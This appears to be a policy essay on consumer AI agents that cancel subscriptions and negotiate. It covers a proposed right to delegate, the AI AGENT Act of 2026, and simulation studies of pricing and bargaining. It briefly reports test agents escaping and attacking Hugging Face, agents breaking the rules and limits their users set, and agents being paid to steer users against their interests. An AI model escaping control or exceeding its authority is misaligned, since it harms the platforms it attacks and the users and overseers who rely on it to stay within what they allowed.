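Antitrust law offers even less. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Supreme Court considered a claim that Verizon had broken competition law by giving rivals poor access to its telephone network, and held that companies have no general duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues expect a platform that blocks an outside agent to rely on this ruling. The main exception comes from a 1985 case in which a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the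 fourth. That company ended a working arrangement, whereas Amazon has never had an arrangement with Perplexity.

A company faces more legal risk if it changes its product only to stop a rival's from working. A court held the medical company C.R. Bard liable after it redesigned a biopsy gun so that other makers' needles no longer fitted, and the coffee company Keurig faces similar claims over machines that rejected other makers' pods. A shop could face the same risk if it rebuilt its checkout only to block outside agents while promoting its own. A newspaper or a gym has no agent of its own to promote, so this argument would rarely help someone who only wants to cancel.

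### The argument for a right to delegate

Pattison and colleagues conclude that legislators should act, and they offer three principles to guide them. The main one, delegation, is that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent that they have authorised and that can prove its authorisation. The agent needs no permission of its own because the user is only exercising an existing right through it. They compare the agent to someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't, where a hospital that ignores that person overrides the patient.

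The comparison is strongest for people who find websites hard to use because of illness, disability or limited English, and weaker for healthy subscribers who can cancel without help. But the principle also limits the agent, which loses the protection if it does something its user never asked for, such as collecting pages to train its maker's AI model while cancelling a subscription.

Pattison and colleagues think legislators are most likely to accept the transparency part, in which agents are identified and blocks on them are openly declared, since governments already require many kinds of disclosure.

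Proportional restriction means that a company may limit agents only to prevent a concrete harm, which it can show from past incidents or safety tests. The limit has to serve that purpose, be the mildest one that works, and not do more harm than good. If a streaming service puts a puzzle in front of its cancel button, citing fraud, the puzzle fails because a confirmation email would protect the customer just as well. A shop that makes the account holder approve a $500 gift-card order would probably pass. Pattison and colleagues would also let some places exclude agents altogether, such as online support groups meant for people.

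If sites have to admit customers' agents, companies that scrape pages in bulk may pretend to be acting for customers. Pattison and colleagues reply that a site could still block any visitor that failed to identify itself and its user properly. That deals with impostors, but it works less well against the maker of a popular free agent that really does act for its users and also keeps a copy of everything it sees. The site receives the same requests whether or not the agent keeps copies, so only somebody who could inspect the maker's records would find out.

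Some researchers think people shouldn't build fully autonomous agents, because criminals can hijack them and large numbers of them may fail together or collude. Pattison and colleagues reply that they are defending agents with limited authority and a duty to their users, and that companies are building agents anyway. But agents don't reliably stay within their authority. In simulations by Vasudevan and colleagues, even models that reached the right outcome often broke a procedural rule on the way. So a site has some reason to doubt that an agent will do only what its user allowed, even if its credential is perfect. This is a stronger argument for restricting risky actions than for a general ban.

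Pattison and colleagues want a new law, which is a good reply to legal experts who might object that Trinko already settles the matter because the Supreme Court has refused to make companies share what they own. Verizon had to share its network because Congress had passed a law in 1996 requiring it.

Pattison and colleagues are less sure what to say about inequality. Early experiments suggest that when two agents negotiate, the weaker one tends to get a worse deal, so people who can afford better agents may gain while others lose. A basic agent for everyone might help, but they admit that the problem won't be easy to solve. They add that platforms already have great power over their users, and that agents could reduce it.

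### What the AI AGENT Act would require

A bill in Congress, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, is close to these ideas. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a discussion draft on 29 June and introduced the bill on 21 July. Under the draft, users of a large online platform could appoint agents to manage their "online interactions, electronic commerce decisions, user-generated content, and account settings". The platform would have to maintain an interface for those agents and treat them on the same terms as the users themselves.

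The list doesn't name cancellation, but ending a paid plan is surely a commerce decision or an account setting. But the agent would get no more access than its user has. If a company made everyone phone to cancel, it wouldn't have to give the agent a cancel button.

The law would cover only products with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in some month of the previous year. That includes Amazon, the big phone companies and probably Netflix, but not The Wall Street Journal, LA Fitness or the parking app that double-charged its drivers. Nearly all businesses that sell subscriptions would be exempt. The threshold makes sense as a limit on who has to build and maintain an interface, but much of the obstruction people meet comes from smaller companies, which could go on blocking agents.

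The law would give Meta's Muse a right to access Amazon, but it would also require Facebook to admit rival agents. A platform that connects its own agent would have to offer competing agents an equally good connection, which would affect Amazon's plans for Rufus.

#### When a platform could refuse

A platform could block an agent if the agent's maker hadn't registered with the FTC, if the agent repeatedly helped with fraud, or if the customer had withdrawn consent. It could also set privacy and security standards if it filed them with the FTC for publication. If it blocked an agent for failing those standards, it would have to tell the maker why, send the FTC a report for publication, and give the maker time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The maker could appeal to the FTC.

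This would end secret refusals, at least on the largest sites, but the process could be slow. The agent could stay locked out while its maker repaired it, and the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal. Winning an appeal months later would do little for someone trying to cancel a free trial that ends on Friday. The notice would also go to the agent's maker, so the user would depend on the maker to pass it on.

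Platforms could charge for heavy use, in proportion to the "cost, complexity, and risk" of giving access. Agent makers could ask the FTC to review a fee. A regulator can check costs, but a platform that dislikes agents could use risk to justify a high fee.

The draft would also prohibit changes to an interface or terms of use that have the purpose or "substantial effect" of unreasonably denying access. Because the effect alone would be enough, the FTC wouldn't have to prove a company's intent. When setting fines, the FTC would have to treat each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum penalty for breaking an FTC rule is more than $50,000 per violation, so a company that shut out 1,000 customers' agents could in theory face over $50 million in fines.

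#### What agents would owe their users

In return for access, an agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to keep records of its actions and show them to the user on request. It could not use or keep the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale, which would have stopped Unrollme's business. Users could not waive these duties by accepting terms of service, so makers could not rely on the kind of small print that led Unrollme's users to lose in court.

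This is close to the duty of loyalty that Owens and Law want, but the enforcement is weaker than the duty. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. A maker would have to take reasonable measures to ensure its agents comply, and would be responsible for their breaches when these formed a "pattern or practice", so one disastrous purchase might not be enough.

Makers could register by certifying themselves, and the FTC or an approved certification body would check within 180 days. People who run an agent only for themselves would also have to register, which would be a nuisance for hobbyists but much easier than becoming a licensed payment company in Europe. An agent would also have to act openly, so a maker that disguised its agent as an ordinary browser, as Amazon accuses Perplexity of doing, couldn't claim the right.

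The draft doesn't name the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law, and it leaves in place "any other privacy or security provision of Federal law". A platform might argue that this includes the CFAA and that an agent violates it by continuing to access the platform after being refused. An agent with a legal right of access would have a strong defense, but Congress could avoid the lawsuit by stating in the bill that such access doesn't violate the CFAA.

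#### The bill's prospects

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) says the senator's bill would give "trusted" agents secure access to major platforms and require them to serve their users. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (Tech Policy Press) welcomes the prospect of independent agents that help people get past dark patterns and find the best deals.

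On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Warner cited the attack in support of the bill, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Those agents weren't working for consumers, but companies required to let in outside software could reasonably point to the attack when asking for strict security standards.

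Warner is the bill's only sponsor, according to its official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee as S. 5051 and appears to have gone no further. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

Pattison and colleagues think a law of this kind could attract both parties, because many Democrats object to the platforms' economic power and many Republicans object to their influence over what people read. Supporters had similar hopes for an earlier bill to stop large platforms favouring their own products, but Congress never passed it. A new version of Warner's bill would also need the signature of a president who opposes robust regulation, or enough votes to override a veto.

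## Would widespread use shift power toward consumers?

If companies had to allow agents, as Warner's bill would require of the largest platforms, many more people would probably use them. The first users' savings are a poor guide to the effects of widespread use. When one person's agent cancels a forgotten $10-a-month subscription, that person saves $120 a year and the seller has no reason to change anything. But a seller that loses a third of its subscriptions this way will reconsider its prices, offers and cancellation page.

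### When forgotten subscriptions end

Suppose a streaming service has 1,000 subscribers at $10 a month, and 300 of them no longer watch it. If agents cancel all 300, the service has to charge the remaining 700 about $14.29 to keep taking in $10,000 a month. The 300 save a total of $3,000 a month, and the remaining subscribers pay $3,000 more. If only half of the 300 have agents, the service has to charge the remaining 850 about $11.76 to keep the same revenue. The 150 without agents then pay about $21 more a year for something they still don't watch.

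This assumes that the service can raise its price without losing anyone, and a company that could do that would already have done it. Forgetful subscribers help keep the price high because they pay whatever the service charges. Suppose that each $1 increase drives away 100 viewers, each $1 cut attracts another 100, and an additional subscriber costs the service nothing. If the service earns most by charging $10 when it has 300 forgetful subscribers, it would earn most by charging $8.50 without them.

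| Forgotten subscriptions that agents cancel | Price that keeps revenue at $10,000 if nobody else leaves | Most profitable price if viewers respond to it | Revenue at the most profitable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10,000 |
| 150 | $11.76 | $9.25 | $8,556 |
| 300 | $14.29 | $8.50 | $7,225 |

At $14.29 the service would keep only about 271 viewers and take in less than $3,900. The figure of 100 viewers per dollar is illustrative, but the best price falls whenever the company was already charging the most profitable price and forgetful subscribers ignored that price.

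Viewers could still lose out. If the service spends $9,000 a month on programmes, it can no longer cover that at any price, so it has to make cheaper programmes or close. If all its rivals depended on forgetful customers too, they would face the same choice, and viewers might find no cheaper service. The example is also mild, because the 300 forgetful subscribers add 43% to what the viewers pay, about half of the 87% that Einav and colleagues estimated inertia adds on average.

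Easier cancellation might also bring in new customers. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* cites a 24% to 36% drop in newspaper sign-ups under automatic renewal. If agents removed this effect completely, sign-ups would rise by 32% to 56%. The service with 700 viewers would then have 920 to 1,090 at the old price, replacing most or all of the lost revenue. This is optimistic, since people who join only because they can easily leave will probably leave sooner.

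### How simulated sellers responded

Consumer agents are too new to show how real companies would change their prices in response. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates a car rental market in which AI models play 200 renters, their agents and six rental companies.

The companies charged a daily rate of about $70 although each rental cost them $80, and made up the difference with two fees. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which renters could avoid only by filling the tank themselves. The other was for a preselected optional extra of up to $12, which an agent could cancel online. Huang and Xiao gave agents to half of the renters and compared markets in which the companies could change their terms with markets in which they couldn't.

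The agents raised the share of extras cancelled in time from 36% to 97%. Renters with agents spent $13.70 less per day when the companies' terms stayed fixed, but only $8.70 less once the companies adapted. The companies raised the daily rate by $4.40 and recovered about 55% of the fee income they had lost. Some of the remaining saving came from avoided taxi fares rather than lower fees. Renters without agents sometimes never finished booking a car and paid $120 for taxis, which the agents almost always prevented.

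A simpler model had predicted that renters without agents would pay $3.60 a day more. In the full simulation they paid $0.40 more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, because the companies also cut their fees for everyone, which offset the higher rate. The result depended on how much the companies earned from fees before agents arrived. In the clearest results across seven versions of the market, renters without agents paid anywhere from $3.60 more, where those earnings were large, to $4.70 less, where they were small.

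These renters read the terms on 82.5% of days, while Huang and Xiao cite field research in which 0.1% to 1% of shoppers did. This gap affects the results on obstruction as well as prices. The companies could require customers to phone to cancel, which cut the agents' success rate to 13%, or add CAPTCHAs and confusing screens. Few did, probably because renters who read the terms preferred companies with a badge for clear pricing and easy cancellation. When Huang and Xiao replaced them with simpler renters who didn't read the terms, half of the companies used obstruction. Real customers are more like the simpler renters, so phone-only cancellation is a more serious threat than the main result suggests.

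### Discounts, renewals and single uses

Loyal customers stopped subsidising others in British home and motor insurance after the FCA required insurers to offer renewing customers a price no higher than a new customer would pay. The FCA expected the cheapest introductory deals to disappear but estimated that customers overall would save £4.2 billion over ten years. According to its *Premium hikes driven by claims costs*, the reform has had the intended effect on the price gap between new and existing customers.

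If agents questioned every renewal quote, insurers would probably have to stop charging renewing customers more than new ones, even without a rule against it. People who never switch would pay less, while people who already switch every year would lose their bargains. But as long as only some customers have agents, insurers not bound by such a rule could keep overcharging the rest.

Better retention deals might not last either. Suppose a subscription service offers three months at half price to anyone who starts to cancel. This costs little if 50 of its 1,000 subscribers try to cancel. If agents for 700 subscribers start cancelling every few months to get the discount, most customers pay half price. The service would then withdraw the offer or raise the full price, and the higher price would fall on people who don't haggle.

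Some sellers may stop relying on subscriptions. In October 2026 PYMNTS reported that payment systems from Amazon's cloud business, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard let agents buy a single use of a service, and that providers were moving towards charging per use, often a few cents. Someone who watches two films a month at $2 each would pay $4 instead of $10 for a subscription, and nothing in a month when they forgot about the service. People who watch a film every night would be better off subscribing, though the subscription might cost more once light viewers had left.

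### Cheaper searching and bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets help to explain how businesses organise themselves. These costs include finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps its promises. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do all of this very cheaply. They expect the clearest gains where companies profit from customers' mistakes, such as paying for a phone plan that doesn't fit their usage. An agent can also haggle more patiently than a person, dealing with many sellers at once and starting months before its user needs anything.

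Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, also list reasons why prices might not fall. Companies may make their prices harder to compare, or learn enough from agents to charge each customer as much as that customer will pay. Requests that take little effort to send can also overwhelm the people who receive them, as employers have found with AI-written job applications and ombudsmen with AI-written complaints.

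Many economists expected the internet to remove most price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to. One explanation is that people's time became more valuable as searching became quicker, so they still didn't search for long. The value of people's time doesn't limit how long agents can search. But agents may match people so well with particular products that fewer alternatives seem good enough, which would let sellers charge more.

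Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues found the same tension in a mathematical model in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026). When similar firms set their own prices, making search easier never left consumers worse off, but making it more informative sometimes did, because it weakened competition. For example, an agent might ask four caterers whether they can handle a guest's allergy and find that only one can. Its user avoids a bad meal, but that caterer now has little reason to lower the price.

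A more accurate agent can also leave consumers worse off because of how sellers respond to it. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, had an AI buyer choose between two subscription sellers, each of which could pick one of three markups and one of three ways to describe its fees. The buyer chose the best offer 84% of the time with a calculator, but only 69% of the time when it instead received a verified total price for each offer. Ning then worked out which prices would be stable if each seller tried to maximise its profit. In the worst stable outcome for consumers, they gained 53 units with verified totals and 33 with the calculator.

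Ning attributes this to where the buyer makes mistakes. A buyer that is right most of the time but errs at the most profitable prices gives sellers a reason to choose those prices. The result is fragile, because when Ning recalculated the stable prices on resampled data, the advantage of verified totals ranged from minus 13 to 34 units. Still, it gives regulators some reason to require sellers to state a full price, even if agents can calculate it themselves.

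Some consumers can also lose in markets where consumers gain on average. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform whose AI assistant can look at products beyond those the platform sells. Depending on which products the platform carries, consumers as a group may gain at the platform's expense or lose while it gains. Even when both gain, some shoppers pay higher prices.

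*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) adds that agents may misunderstand what people want. One agent's mistake affects a single purchase, but if many agents make the same mistake, prices stop reflecting what people prefer.

Agents may also search badly when they have many options. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Some models came close to the best possible result when they received only the three best matches. When the search returned 100 businesses instead, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

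The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Newer models may be less prone to this, but if many customers' agents accept the first proposal, companies will compete on speed rather than price.

### When the company has an agent too

Agents cut costs for companies as well. Companies now pay staff to talk customers out of leaving or to ask for the same receipt twice. A company's agent can do this with every customer at once, so each of the 1,000 double-charged drivers could face an agent that keeps objecting. The company may also gain from delay, because it collects another $10 for each month its agent keeps a subscriber's agent talking. The drivers can go to their banks, which have a legal deadline for answering, but a subscriber who wants to cancel usually has no such deadline to rely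 on.

Companies may also have better AI negotiators than consumers do. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI models by having them bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, cars and homes. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model, with five different budgets. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than in deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, while weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. These figures come from 39 deals that all the pairings completed, with an average price of over $1 million, so they mostly reflect expensive homes.

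The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model against the weakest seller moved the discount by 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against the weakest buyer moved it by 14.9 points. Upgrading a consumer's agent may therefore make less difference than the company's choice of agent.

Weak agents also made mistakes that would hurt a real user more than a 2% higher price. The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to spend more than its budget in about 12% of cases, and some agents kept haggling after the seller had made a final offer. Others revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the list price.

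In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees, gave each a $100 budget, and had agents interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals people carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

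Anthropic ran the same market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of the four runs, it randomly gave some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals each. Sellers with Opus received $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a buyer with Haiku paid roughly 12% more. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

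Most people did not notice the difference. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Anthropic sells the stronger model at a higher price, so it has an interest in this finding. Still, the people who lost money in the experiment had little chance of discovering it, like shoppers who never learn that Honey withheld a better discount code.

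Other experiments show that a stronger model does not always get better deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates bargaining between businesses, the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per deal as a buyer, compared with $2,059 for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o-mini haggled more aggressively but closed deals less reliably, which might suit a shopper who can walk away but would not suit someone who needs a plumber today.

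*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models and found that, contrary to standard theory, the less informed agent got more of the gains from a deal. The better-informed agents may have been too honest about what they knew. Any advantage this gives consumers may not last, because companies can choose agents that disclose less or instruct theirs to.

It is unclear how much users could improve a weak agent with better instructions. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to haggle hard had no significant effect on prices. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyzed about 120,000 negotiations by agents whose instructions people had written for a competition. It concluded that principles from human negotiation still matter for AI.

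An agent can also weaken its user's position by describing them to a seller. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an AI agent shopped for headphones for imaginary people, such as a consultant who travels often. Each profile implied the most the shopper would pay, from $50 to $500, without mentioning any sum. Another AI model read the conversation with the seller and estimated that maximum. On average, its estimate rose by $1 for every $1 increase in the maximum. Removing all references to the shopper's job and lifestyle from the transcript hardly helped, because the agent's questions revealed enough.

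When the agent instead received an exact budget and an order to keep it secret, the estimate rose by only 21 cents per dollar. So a user might give away less by saying "my limit is $200, don't reveal it" than by explaining who the headphones are for. But the explanation also helps the agent choose well. Alavi and Nozari suggest routing requests through an intermediary that hides who is asking, or varying the profile the agent uses, though both would make the agent's choices less personal.

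### Who would be left without an agent?

The people who lose most from inertia, such as those who take out expensive cash advances, may not be the ones who use agents. Rowan costs $15 a month and requires a linked bank account and a compatible phone. Few Americans say they would completely trust AI with financial tasks.

In the rental simulation, renters without agents mostly missed out on savings rather than paying higher prices. The forgetful subscribers who pay $11.76 in the first example would be worse off only if the company could raise its price without losing many viewers. People without agents are therefore most at risk from companies with few competitors, because those companies' other customers have no good alternative.

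A gap between good and bad agents is harder to close. Besides a basic agent for everyone, Pattison and colleagues mention credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. That could work between individuals, such as two people negotiating over a used bicycle. It would be awkward for an insurer, which would have to keep a weaker agent for customers with weak agents. Customers also couldn't easily check which of the insurer's agents they were dealing with.

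Pattison and colleagues also say it is an open question whether agents of unequal quality would be worse than the inequality that already exists. Such agents could narrow the gap between customers. For example, suppose a confident customer who phones an insurer gets $50 off, while one who never phones gets nothing. If a free agent could get everyone $40 off and a paid one could get $50, the gap would shrink to $10.

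### Would agent makers become the new gatekeepers?

Kapoor and colleagues want small companies to be able to build agents that represent only their users. But Shahidi and colleagues argue that if only the companies that build the underlying AI models can make agents that work well, the market for agents will probably be as concentrated as the market for models.

If agents became widely used, a few popular ones could determine which sellers customers see. Sellers already pay Amazon billions of dollars a year for prominent positions. They might pay agents' makers instead and pass the cost on to buyers. Cancellation could also become harder again. If a streaming service paid an agent's maker $5 for every subscriber who accepted a three-month pause, the maker would have a reason to make the agent recommend pausing over cancelling, and the obstruction would come from the customer's own software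 instead of the service's website.

Users could protect themselves by switching agents if they could take their history and preferences with them. Switching would be easier if smaller makers' agents were nearly as good. In the bargaining experiments, using a weaker model cost buyers about 1% to 12%. In the study of flight recommendations, the sponsored ticket cost almost twice as much as the alternative. For many purchases, then, a slightly worse agent that takes no money from sellers would be a better choice than the strongest one that does.
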